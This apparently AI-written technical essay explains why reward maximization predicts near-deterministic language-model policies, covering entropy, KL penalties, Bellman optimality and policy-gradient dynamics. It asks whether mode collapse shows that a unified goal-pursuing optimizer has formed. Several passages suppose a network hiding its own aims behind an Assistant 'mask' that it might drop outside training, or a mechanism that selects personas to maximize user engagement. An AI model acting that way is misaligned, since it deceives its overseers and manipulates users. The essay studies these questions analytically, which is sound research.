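# Why reward maximization predicts near-deterministic policies, and what that says about whether an agent has formed

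## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Mode collapse is the loss of variety in a language model's outputs after further training, so that a model that once gave many different replies to the same request gives nearly the same reply every time. Researchers have found it in stories, survey answers, mathematics and answers to requests for a random number. Collapse may be a sign that training has built a single goal-pursuing system inside the model, or the training objective may produce collapse whether or not such a system has formed.

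Random numbers are the plainest case, because no answer is better than any other. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked language models for a random integer between 1 and 30 and computed the probability of each answer directly, without sampling. Gemma-3-4b, a small open-weight model from Google, gave 17 a probability of about 3 percent before instruction tuning (the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant), close to the one in thirty of a fair draw. After tuning, the probability of 17 was 99.96 percent. In all 15 before-and-after pairs that Ansari compared, the tuned model was further from an even spread. The favourite number varied, and the untuned model's preference did not predict it. Qwen3-1.7B, from Alibaba, leaned towards 17 before tuning but settled on 15 afterwards.

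Large commercial models do the same. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100 in 200 calls, and it returned 42 in 78 percent of them. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model returned 37 in 52 percent of calls. When told to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A every time, yet it gave the right proportions when asked to describe the distribution. A model whose output has collapsed may therefore still know the distribution. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares stories that begin "Once upon a time" and finds much less variety after instruction tuning, including in their settings.

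None of these comparisons isolates reinforcement learning, since instruction tuning usually mixes several methods. Jang and colleagues could measure each stage separately in OLMo-2, an openly documented model family. The average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.236 in the untuned model to 0.321 after imitation of example replies, 0.411 after training on preferred and rejected replies, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning, which added the least. An early discussion, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), first attributed an OpenAI model's behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but was later corrected because the model had probably never had that training.

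### From text predictor to trained policy

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Good prediction needs more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at the AI company Anthropic, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a network has to model what the characters in a novel believe and want in order to continue a scene. They call such a simulated character a persona. Developers then lay out text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the network writes the Assistant's lines. Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, adjusts the network so that those lines suit the developer. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant, a character in the text, from the network that writes it.

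Reinforcement learning is one method of post-training. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each a numerical reward, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. An outcome reward depends only on the finished output. For example, a correct answer to a mathematics problem might get 1 and a wrong one 0, so two different lines of reasoning that end in the same answer get the same reward.

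In this setting, a policy is the model's probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A near-deterministic policy puts almost all the probability on one output for a given prompt. Expected reward is the average score of outputs sampled from the policy.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, the formula is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

and the unit is the bit. A 50/50 choice has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A 99/1 choice has 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. At 100/0 nothing is left to chance and the entropy is zero. In Ansari's test gemma-3-4b went from about 4.8 bits, where 4.9 is the most that thirty options allow, to less than 0.01.

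Many training recipes add a cost for moving away from the reference model, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of each output, with the average taken over the new policy's outputs. If the reference model splits two answers 50/50 and the trained policy splits them 99/1, the divergence is about 0.92 bits. A coefficient, beta, sets the price per unit, so that training maximizes

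expected reward − β × KL divergence.

The larger beta is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point. Some training recipes omit the KL penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2, as using automatically checkable rewards and no KL penalty.

### Three things called collapse

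Papers use "collapse" for at least three measurements, and a model can show one without another.

**Low entropy per token.** *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines policy entropy as the entropy of the model's distribution over possible next tokens at each position in a reply, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Long replies can still vary widely when this value is low, because the entropies add up along the text. At an average of 0.1 bits per token, a reply of 500 tokens carries 50 bits, as much uncertainty as a fair draw from 2⁵⁰ different texts. Near-certainty at each token amounts to a near-deterministic policy only when the answer is a token or two long, as with the random integers.

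**Few distinct answers per prompt.** Researchers measure this by sampling many replies to one prompt and comparing them, and the result depends on whether they compare wording or meaning. On story-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base version of Olmo 3 and the version trained to reason at length, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *The One-Word Census* (2026) attributes the disagreement between diversity metrics to this confusion of form with content. Token entropy and variety across replies do often move together. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the variety of short word sequences tracked token entropy through the training of a mathematics model, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 over four settings. But the variety of word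 sequences measures wording, so the correlation doesn't show how variety in meaning changed.

**Sameness across prompts** means that unrelated requests draw replies with the same theme, structure or tone. A deterministic language model doesn't necessarily show this sameness. It can have a single fixed reply for each prompt and still respond to every prompt differently, just as a calculator always gives the same answer to a given sum but different answers to different sums. Karouzos and colleagues report an earlier finding by Kirk and colleagues that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety both among replies to the same prompt and across prompts.

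The mathematics of reward maximization describes the distribution over whole outputs for each prompt, so it bears most directly on whether a model repeats the same answer when given the same prompt again. Such repetition can be appropriate. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of an assistant that is 90 percent sure the answer to a question is yes. It does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" 90 percent of the time and "no" the other 10 percent.

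### The two hypotheses

A unified optimizer is a single system inside the model that represents a goal, compares possible outputs by what they would bring about, and picks outputs because they serve the goal. The same system does this in coding, conversation and every other context. People who take this possibility seriously need not think that the system is conscious or resembles a human mind, or that its goal is the reward itself. The idea is close to what Marks and colleagues mean by agency. On their account, an agent prefers some futures to others, works out what its actions would lead to, and acts to bring about the futures it prefers. They also give a reason to expect such a system. Networks that began from random weights have reached superhuman play in chess and Go through reinforcement learning, with no human games to imitate, so reinforcement learning can build goal-directed behaviour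 that doesn't come from simulated characters. The more reinforcement learning a language model receives, the more opportunity there is for the same thing to happen. Collapse fits this picture easily, because a system that ranks its options and takes the best one doesn't choose the others.

The rival hypothesis is a peaked persona distribution, in which the model still simulates characters, as it did after pretraining, but now puts nearly all its weight on one of them. Marks and colleagues describe a strict version, "fine-tuning = conditioning", in which each training episode is evidence about which character is speaking. Training the model towards a particular reply raises the weight of characters who would have given it and lowers the weight of the rest. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong for the evidence, but think training probably does reuse the machinery for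 simulating characters, because that machinery already exists and post-training mostly targets behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could show.

Under the persona hypothesis, the Assistant can have goals and plans, but they belong to the character. A single character can still give different answers to the same question, as a person in a novel might when asked repeatedly for a random number. A model might put its weight on a single persona without putting it on a single output, or the reverse. The boundary between the hypotheses is blurry, because long training could reshape the Assistant until it resembled no character in the pretraining text. Whether to call the result a persona or an optimizer would then be partly a matter of definition.

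Marks and colleagues describe a spectrum of views on where an assistant's agency comes from. At one end, the "shoggoth" view (named after a Lovecraft monster) holds that the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant as a mask, which it might drop in situations very different from training. This is the strongest form of the unified optimizer. At the other end, the "operating system" view treats the network as a simulation engine that has no more aims of its own than the laws of physics do. All aims belong to the simulated character. A looser version of this view allows small additions to the engine, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, as long as they add no agency.

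The "router" view lies between these two and holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses among characters. For example, if developers train an assistant to keep users engaged, the network might learn to search its characters for one that holds the user's attention. The whole system would then act as if engagement were its goal, even though none of the characters had that goal. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude compared with the characters it selects and to generalize poorly beyond its training. They also expect that developers could guess its aim from the training itself. They say they are uncertain which of these views is right, and that the answer may change as training methods do.

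### The argument under examination

If the objective is enough to explain collapse, the explanation should not depend on the details of one algorithm. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) claims that entropy collapse arises at a more fundamental level than any particular reinforcement-learning method or implementation trick. Other researchers it cites look for causes in the update rule or the network's architecture. The argument from the objective to the two hypotheses has four steps.

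1. **Reward maximization has near-deterministic optima.** If training maximizes expected reward and nothing else, no policy beats one that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the result distribution collapse, and *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same observation about training on human preferences. When several outputs tie for the top score, the probability may sit anywhere among them.

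2. **A KL penalty turns reward maximization into an update of a prior.** With the penalty in place, the best policy is the tilted distribution: the reference model's probabilities, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses the result to connect reinforcement learning with the conditioning of a pretrained predictor. The penalty does not rule collapse out, because a small enough beta can still leave almost all the probability on one output.

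3. **Both hypotheses therefore predict collapse.** A unified optimizer that had learned what earns reward would produce the best-scoring output it could find. A model that simulates characters, after a strong enough update, would concentrate on the character whose replies score best and on the replies that earned the score. This step passes from the best policy under an objective to the policy that training actually reaches.

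4. **Collapse alone therefore does not choose between them.** An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it was more probable under the one than under the other. If collapse is about equally probable under both, then finding it in a trained model leaves the odds between a unified optimizer and a peaked persona distribution where they were.

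## Why the best policy under a fixed reward is usually deterministic

Suppose that a prompt has a finite number of possible outputs, and that each output *y* has a fixed reward *r*(*y*). A policy gives output *y* the probability π(*y*), so its expected reward is

*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*).

This is a weighted average of the rewards, with the probabilities as the weights, and no average is higher than the largest number in it. Let *r*ₘₐₓ be the highest reward available. Because the probabilities sum to one, the policy falls short of it by

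*r*ₘₐₓ − *J*(π) = Σ π(*y*) [*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*(*y*)].

Each term in this sum is zero or positive, and a term is positive whenever the policy gives some probability to an output that scores less than *r*ₘₐₓ. So a policy reaches the maximum only if it gives such outputs zero probability. If only one output scores *r*ₘₐₓ, the best policy gives it a probability of 1.

For example, take three outputs with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2:

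| Policy | A (reward 1.0) | B (reward 0.9) | C (reward 0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| Nothing on C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Everything on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

B is nearly as good as A, but the best policy never produces it. Moving probability from B to A raises the expected reward by 0.1 per unit, whether B has a probability of 0.3 or 0.001. Because expected reward is linear in the probabilities, there is no point at which it is better to stop. The possible policies form a triangle whose corners are the three deterministic policies, and a linear function on a triangle always reaches its maximum at a corner. If two corners tie, every point on the edge between them is equally good.

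The best policy excludes B however small B's disadvantage is. But if B scored 0.999, an even split between A and B would fall only 0.0005 short of the maximum. A policy can therefore be far from deterministic and still be almost optimal, and the proof doesn't show that training gets rid of such policies.

### Decisions over many steps

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a sequence of decisions. At each step the world is in some state and the policy picks an action. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, and a reward follows. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) scores a policy by its expected discounted return, which is the expected sum of all rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The policy may be random, change over time and depend on everything that has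 happened so far.

None of this freedom improves the best achievable return. If there are finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state does at least as well as every other policy, from every starting state. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2014) credits the existence of an optimal deterministic policy to Richard Bellman's work of 1957. The proof uses the equation that now has his name:

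*v*(*s*) = maxₐ [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s′*)].

Here *v*(*s*) is the best return available from state *s*, *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward for action *a*, and *P* gives the probability of each next state *s′*. The proof has four steps.

1. The equation has exactly one solution. If we put two different guesses for *v* into the right-hand side, the results are closer together than the guesses were, by a factor of at least γ. Repeating this brings every guess to the same *v*.
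2. At any one state, once *v* is known, each action has a single number as its value. A random choice of action is worth the weighted average of these numbers, so the argument about outputs A, B and C applies again and some single action is at least as good as any mixture.
3. Picking such an action at every state gives a deterministic policy. Its return satisfies the same equation, so its return is *v*.
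4. No other policy can do better. Whatever has happened so far, taking one step under any policy and then collecting *v* is worth at most *v* at the current state. Applying this bound over more and more steps leaves a remainder that discounting shrinks to zero.

A random environment doesn't by itself justify a random policy. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an action leads to a good state with probability *p* and to a bad state otherwise, and a second action reverses these probabilities. Only the good state gives a reward, and both states lead back to the start. If *p* is 0.6, a policy that takes the first action 60 percent of the time, to match the odds, reaches the good state with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A policy that always takes the first action reaches it with probability 0.6. If *p* is exactly 0.5, the two actions are equally good and any mixture is optimal.

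Over several steps, the return is no longer linear in the policy's action probabilities, because the probability of a path is a product of them. It becomes linear again if we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Grand-Clément shows that these frequencies form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of the triangle, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls this "hidden convexity", because the problem looks difficult in one set of variables but is well-behaved in another.

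Grand-Clément also gives two caveats to the theorem. It guarantees that a deterministic optimal policy exists, but random policies may be optimal too, as long as they use only actions that attain the maximum in Bellman's equation. And a policy can be optimal for a given starting point while behaving badly in states it never reaches from there. The second caveat matters for language models because training covers a limited set of prompts. If a prompt never comes up in training and has no part in the expected reward, an optimal policy may respond to it in any way.

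### Applying the result to language models

We can treat a language model as a policy in two ways, and both give the same answer. One is to treat each token as an action, with the prompt and the tokens so far as the state. A deterministic policy then picks one next token in each state, so it produces one output per prompt. The other is to treat the whole output as a single action, and then the weighted-average proof applies directly.

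Korbak and colleagues take the second approach. They treat the model as a probability distribution over complete sequences, and point out that maximizing expected reward then means finding the sequence with the highest reward, or the sequences that tie for it.

Korbak and colleagues argue that two common explanations for collapse, insufficient exploration and a faulty reward, are not the root of the problem. A model can get stuck on an output because it never tried better ones, but even if training sampled every possible sequence uniformly, the optimal policy would still put all its probability on the best one. A model might also exploit a faulty reward with some strange high-scoring text. But a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would have the same kind of optimum, and people still wouldn't want a model that could write only one text, however good. Both points follow from the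 proof, which doesn't involve exploration and works for any fixed reward.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that collapse happens in practice, citing earlier work that found less fluent or less varied outputs in translation, summarization, story generation, video captioning, dialogue, code generation and attempts to remove bias from models. These results are consistent with the proof but don't test it on its own, because the starting model and the update rule also affect the outcome of training.

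Sometimes a user wants only the single best output, such as the best translation of a sentence. Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for producing only that output, but give two reasons to keep the whole distribution. First, a model's probabilities can show how uncertain it is, and for large models these estimates are often accurate. Second, the most probable output is often poor, and methods that use many samples can improve on it, for example by sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer.

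The claim in their abstract that maximizing reward "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse" is too strong. It is true of the optimum when one output scores higher than all the others, but when many outputs share the top score, some optimal policies are very varied.

### Ties and correctness rewards

Suppose a model is prompted for a prime number between 10 and 20, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correct answers are 11, 13, 17 and 19. A policy that always answers 17 has an expected reward of 1, and so does a policy that gives each of the four a probability of one quarter. Maximizing expected reward therefore doesn't favor either policy, even though the first has zero entropy and the second has 2 bits.

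This happens with every 0/1 correctness reward, because expected reward is then the total probability of a correct answer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes this point using Pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* independent samples is correct. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from an automatic check.) The part of the objective that comes from the checker is the same as Pass@1. The paper scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, but the optimal policies don't change when you add a constant to all the rewards or multiply them by a positive number.

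Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the set of policies that maximize expected reward in this setting as infinite, "with no distinguished element". *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the total probability of correct answers, which training maximizes, from the way this total is divided among them, which the objective does not determine. The paper proposes an even division as the target and proves it optimal by two further criteria. It needs those criteria because expected reward is the same for every division of a given total.

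Under a correctness reward, the objective permits collapse but doesn't require it. If a model has learned to answer 17 every time, the reward explains why it no longer gives the wrong answer 15, but not why it no longer gives 13, which is also correct. Something else must explain that, such as the update rule or the model's initial probabilities.

Whether an optimal policy is deterministic also depends on what counts as an output. Many mathematics problems have only one correct final answer, which an optimal policy must always give. But an outcome reward gives the same score to every line of reasoning that leads to that answer, so an optimal policy can still vary its reasoning.

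Small additions to the reward can break these ties. If the checker also deducted a thousandth of a point per token, only the shortest correct outputs would be optimal. Reward models trained on human preferences score each text on a continuous scale, so exact ties at the top should be rare. A deterministic optimum is therefore more likely when training on human preferences than when training on correctness alone, although the top scores may be so close that a policy loses almost no reward by varying among the best outputs.

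### When a random policy is strictly better

When several actions tie for best, a policy that chooses randomly among them does as well as a deterministic one. In some settings where one of the theorem's assumptions fails, a random policy does better.

The theorem assumes that the policy can see the current state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look identical to the policy. In each state, one action earns *R* and moves to the other state, while the other action earns −*R* and stays put, and the action that earns *R* is different in each state. A deterministic policy without memory must take the same action every time, so at best it earns *R* once and then −*R* forever. A coin flip at each step earns zero on average. With *R* = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the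 best deterministic policy has a return of −8, compared with an expected return of 0 for the coin flip.

With memory, the agent doesn't need randomness in this example. A policy that alternates between the two actions loses at most once and then earns *R* at every step, for a return of at least 8. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) also shows that some optimal memoryless policy is deterministic wherever the observation identifies the true state, so randomness is useful only where observations are ambiguous.

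A language model can read everything in its context, including its own earlier replies, so it is rarely in the position of the policy that Singh and colleagues describe. An agent whose earlier steps have dropped out of its context might be. Not knowing something about the user doesn't put a model in that position. Suppose a prompt asks for code without naming a language, and 60 percent of the people who send it want Python and 40 percent want R. Always replying in Python satisfies 60 percent of them. Replying in Python 60 percent of the time and in R the rest of the time satisfies only 52 percent, for the same reason as in Grand-Clément's example.

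Randomness is valuable in a game like rock-paper-scissors only because the opponent can react to the policy, which changes the rewards. A player who always plays rock will lose every round to an opponent who notices, while choosing each move at random with equal probability guarantees an average score of zero. The theorem applies again if the opponent has fixed habits. For example, if the opponent plays rock 40 percent of the time and the other two moves 30 percent each, the best reply is paper every time.

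The same reasoning applies to policies that must do well in the worst case. Grand-Clément treats such problems as a kind of two-player game. In the example with the good and bad states, suppose an adversary sees the policy and then sets *p* anywhere between 0 and 1. The adversary can make either deterministic policy miss the good state every time, but a policy that picks each action half the time reaches it with probability 0.5, whatever the value of *p*.

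Constraints can also make a mixed policy the best one. Belomestny and colleagues describe constrained problems in which the policy maximizes one expected total while keeping other expected totals above set levels. Suppose that a long answer scores 1.0 and takes 1,000 tokens, a short answer scores 0.6 and takes 200, and answers may average no more than 400 tokens. The only deterministic policy within the limit always gives the short answer and scores 0.6. Giving the long answer a quarter of the time uses exactly 400 tokens on average and scores 0.7. In the geometric picture, the constraint cuts off part of the polytope and creates a new corner at a mixed policy. If the limit applied to each answer separately, it would rule out the long answer, and the best policy would be deterministic again.

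Finally, the reward may depend on the policy's own distribution. For example, a developer who wanted variety could add a bonus for entropy. Belomestny and colleagues cite a proof that entropy is strictly concave in the state-action frequencies, so the bonus has the diminishing returns that a fixed reward lacks. If outputs A, B and C again have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and the bonus is 0.1 per bit of entropy, the best probabilities are proportional to 2^(reward/0.1). That gives about 66.5 percent for A, 33.2 percent for B and 0.3 percent for C. This policy scores 1.06 with the bonus included, compared with 1.00 for always choosing A.

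The KL penalty belongs in the same category. Korbak and colleagues rewrite it as part of the reward, so that output *y* earns

*r*(*y*) + β [log π₀(*y*) − log π(*y*)],

where π₀ is the reference model. The more probable the policy makes an output, the less that output earns. The weighted-average proof no longer applies, and the optimum is the tilted distribution instead of a single output.

Scoring several samples together has a similar effect. Suppose the user who wants either Python or R sees two independent replies and is satisfied if at least one is in the right language, so the policy is scored by Pass@2 instead of Pass@1. Always replying in Python still satisfies 60 percent of users, but replying in Python 60 percent of the time now satisfies 76 percent, and no other mixture does better. Mixing helps because the value of one reply now depends on how likely the other is to duplicate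 it.

### One prompt at a time

When training covers many prompts, the objective is an average over them, and the probabilities for one prompt appear only in that prompt's term, so the best policy maximizes reward on each prompt separately. The theorem doesn't imply that the best outputs for different prompts will be similar. They might be if the reward favoured the same feature everywhere, for example if a grader always gave higher scores to replies with bullet points. The theorem also doesn't cover the effect of shared network weights, which can cause training on one prompt to change a model's replies to others.

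The theorem also implies nothing about how a model computes its outputs. Expected reward depends only on the rewards and the output probabilities, so two models with the same probabilities have the same expected reward, even if they compute their outputs differently. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states that a policy is optimal exactly when it is "greedy" with respect to the optimal value function. "Greedy" here describes only which actions the policy takes, though the word may suggest a system that works out the value of each option and takes the highest. A lookup table that stored the best output for every prompt would be greedy in this sense, even though it never compared any options.

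## How policy-gradient training concentrates probability

An optimum matters only if training approaches it. Developers usually train language models with a policy-gradient method, where each update moves the network's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. For a simple enough policy, we can calculate this direction exactly and see which output probability concentrates on and how quickly.

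### The ordinary and the natural gradient

A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. To keep the mathematics simple, suppose that each complete output *y* has its own logit θ(*y*), so that

π(*y*) = exp θ(*y*) / Σ exp θ(*z*).

The difference between two logits is then the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities.

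If we raise θ(*y*) by a tiny amount ε, output *y* gains probability ε π(*y*)(1 − π(*y*)), and every other output *z* loses ε π(*y*) π(*z*). Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the gradient:

∂*J*/∂θ(*y*) = π(*y*) [*r*(*y*) − *J*(π)].

The term in brackets is the advantage of *y*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's current average. If training follows the gradient, each logit moves at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. Logits rise for outputs that score above the average and fall for those below it, but a rare output's logit moves slowly even when its reward is high. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) derives the same formula for decisions over many steps, with an extra factor for how often the policy visits each state.

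The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. The natural gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change, and this cancels the factor π(*y*), so each logit moves at a rate equal to its advantage alone. After a time *t*, the logit of *y* has risen by *t* × *r*(*y*), minus an amount that is the same for every output. Softmax ignores the shared amount, which leaves

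π*ₜ*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*t* *r*(*y*)),

where π₀ is the policy at the start. This has the same form as the tilted distribution, with *t* in the place of 1/β. The natural gradient is relevant to language models because, as Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, point out, it is the prototype for practical methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), versions of which developers use to train language models.

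### Two outputs, followed over time

Take two outputs with rewards of 1 and 0.5 and a policy that starts at 50/50. Let *p* be the probability of the better output. The average reward is 0.5 + 0.5*p*, so the advantages are 0.5(1 − *p*) and −0.5*p*. Under the ordinary gradient, the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) grows at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). Under the natural gradient it grows at a constant 0.5. Solving the two equations gives

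ordinary gradient: *t* = 2 log(odds) + odds − 1/odds

natural gradient: *t* = 2 log(odds),

with natural logarithms.

| Probability of the better output | Odds | Time, ordinary gradient | Time, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 13 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 99 | 108 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1,013 | 13.8 |

Here *t* is roughly the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Under the natural gradient, each additional nine in *p* (from 0.99 to 0.999, for example) takes about 4.6 more units of time. Under the ordinary gradient, each one takes nearly ten times as long as the one before. The ordinary gradient slows down because both of its terms approach zero as *p* approaches 1. The better output's reward barely exceeds the average, and the worse output's reward is still well below average, but that shortfall is multiplied by a probability near zero.

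Policy-gradient training can make a softmax policy nearly but not exactly deterministic. A softmax policy gives every output some probability as long as its logits are finite, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the deterministic optimum lies at infinite parameter values.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The two patterns in the table hold beyond this example. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient converges to the best achievable return from every state, provided that the gradients are exact, the steps are small, training can start from any state, and each action in each state has its own logit. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove that the shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, and that the ordinary gradient cannot do better than this. For the natural gradient with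 exact updates, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that the shortfall shrinks exponentially.

The constants in these results can be very large. Mei and colleagues (2020) ran the ordinary gradient on three outputs with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. With starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two starting probabilities, the policy first moved towards the second-best output and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. Stopping that run at 5,000 updates would have left a policy that had collapsed onto the wrong output.

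Policy-gradient training can slow down even more when reward depends on many steps. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of four actions leads forward and only the far end gives a reward. If the policy takes the right action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient is exponentially small in the length of the chain, although the policy is far from optimal. They conjectured that the ordinary policy gradient could be exponentially slow in general. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports a proof that in some decision processes the method takes exponential time or longer to bring the shortfall from optimal reward below a fixed level. The difficulty arises when the best action has a probability close to zero.

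Pretraining helps with this by giving many good outputs a reasonable probability before reinforcement learning begins. But the theorems do not cover language models, whose outputs share network weights and whose gradients are estimated from samples. They make it plausible that training approaches a near-deterministic policy, but they do not guarantee that it does so within a real training run.

### Entropy can rise before it falls

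A policy can spread out before it concentrates. In the slow example of Mei and colleagues, the policy starts with 94 percent of its probability on the worst output and an entropy of 0.37 bits. Under the natural gradient, the formula above gives probabilities of about 20, 60 and 21 percent at *t* = 5, and an entropy of 1.4 bits. Later, the probability concentrates on the best output and the entropy falls towards zero.

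*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for how entropy changes, which holds to a first approximation. Entropy falls when likely outputs tend to have high advantages and rises when unlikely ones do, with each output weighted by its probability. A model that already prefers good answers will therefore lose entropy from the start of training, and will do so more consistently the better its preferences match the reward. This applies even to algorithms that use fresh samples for every update.

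PPO takes several updates from one batch of samples, which Petrenko and colleagues find worsens the loss of entropy. It also uses clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion. A variant called DAPO lets probabilities rise by 28 percent but fall by only 20 percent, which helps unlikely tokens and keeps entropy up. Rounding error can have the opposite effect. Common training software stores the model's outputs in a 16-bit format, and Petrenko and colleagues prove that this biases the measured change in probability upwards. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early, and unlikely ones have more difficulty gaining probability. These details of training don't change which policies maximize expected reward, but they affect how much entropy is left when training stops.

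### Samples, ties and early luck

Real training can only estimate the gradient from outputs sampled from the policy, which makes the fast natural-gradient method unreliable. Mei and colleagues (2021) studied a version that divides the sampled output's reward by its probability, multiplies the result by the learning rate, and adds it to that output's logit. On average, this equals the exact natural-gradient update. But they prove that every output, including the worst, has some chance of ending up with all the probability.

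In the two-output example, suppose the learning rate is 1 and the policy draws the worse output first. Its logit rises by 0.5/0.5 = 1, and its probability rises from 50 to 73 percent. A second draw of the same output raises the probability to 84 percent, and a third raises it to 91. Multiplying the probabilities along this path gives about a 24 percent chance that the policy draws the worse output forever and never samples the other, whose reward is twice as large. Smaller steps make this less likely.

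The ordinary gradient is safer because its updates shrink as an output becomes dominant, so the other outputs continue to be sampled. Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that its sampled version converges to the best output in probability. They also prove that any method that learns only from its own samples, with no outside information about which outputs are best, must trade speed for reliability. If such a method is certain to find the best output, it can't close the gap in expected reward faster than 1/*t*, so any faster method must sometimes fail to find it.

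The result depends heavily on the baseline, a number that the update subtracts from each reward. In the example, a baseline of 0.75 would make the worse output less probable each time the policy drew it. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that with a fixed negative baseline, which adds to every reward, the natural gradient can settle on the worse of two options. In its experiments, larger steps made this more likely. Widely used methods for language models, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), draw several replies to the same prompt and use their average score as the baseline. This prevents a poor reply from becoming more probable when the group contains a better one. But if all the replies score the same, every advantage is zero, so the update can't restore a better reply that the policy no longer draws.

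The update rule matters most when outputs earn equal reward, because shifting probability between them doesn't change the expected reward. With exact updates, the natural gradient multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded outputs by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. If a model starts out three times as likely to answer 13 as 17, and both are correct, 13 stays three times as likely.

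The ordinary gradient doesn't preserve the ratio. When outputs *a* and *b* tie for the best score, the logarithm of π(*a*)/π(*b*) grows at the rate

[π(*a*) − π(*b*)] × [*r*ₘₐₓ − *J*(π)],

which favours whichever is already more likely. Take two correct answers that start at 30 and 20 percent, with a wrong answer at 50 percent and rewards of 1 and 0. Among correct replies, the split is 60/40 at the start. By the time the policy is 99 percent accurate, at about *t* = 66, the split is 83/17. At 99.9 percent accuracy, around *t* = 560, it is 93/7. The drift slows as accuracy rises but doesn't stop. Both exp(−θ(*a*)) and exp(−θ(*b*)) fall at the same rate, so the difference between them is constant. The likelier answer's logit can therefore grow without limit, while the other approaches a ceiling. In the limit, the likelier answer takes everything.

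This is consistent with the convergence theorem. When several outputs tie for the highest reward, Mei and colleagues (2020) track their total probability, which goes to 1. The theorem doesn't determine how that total is divided among them.

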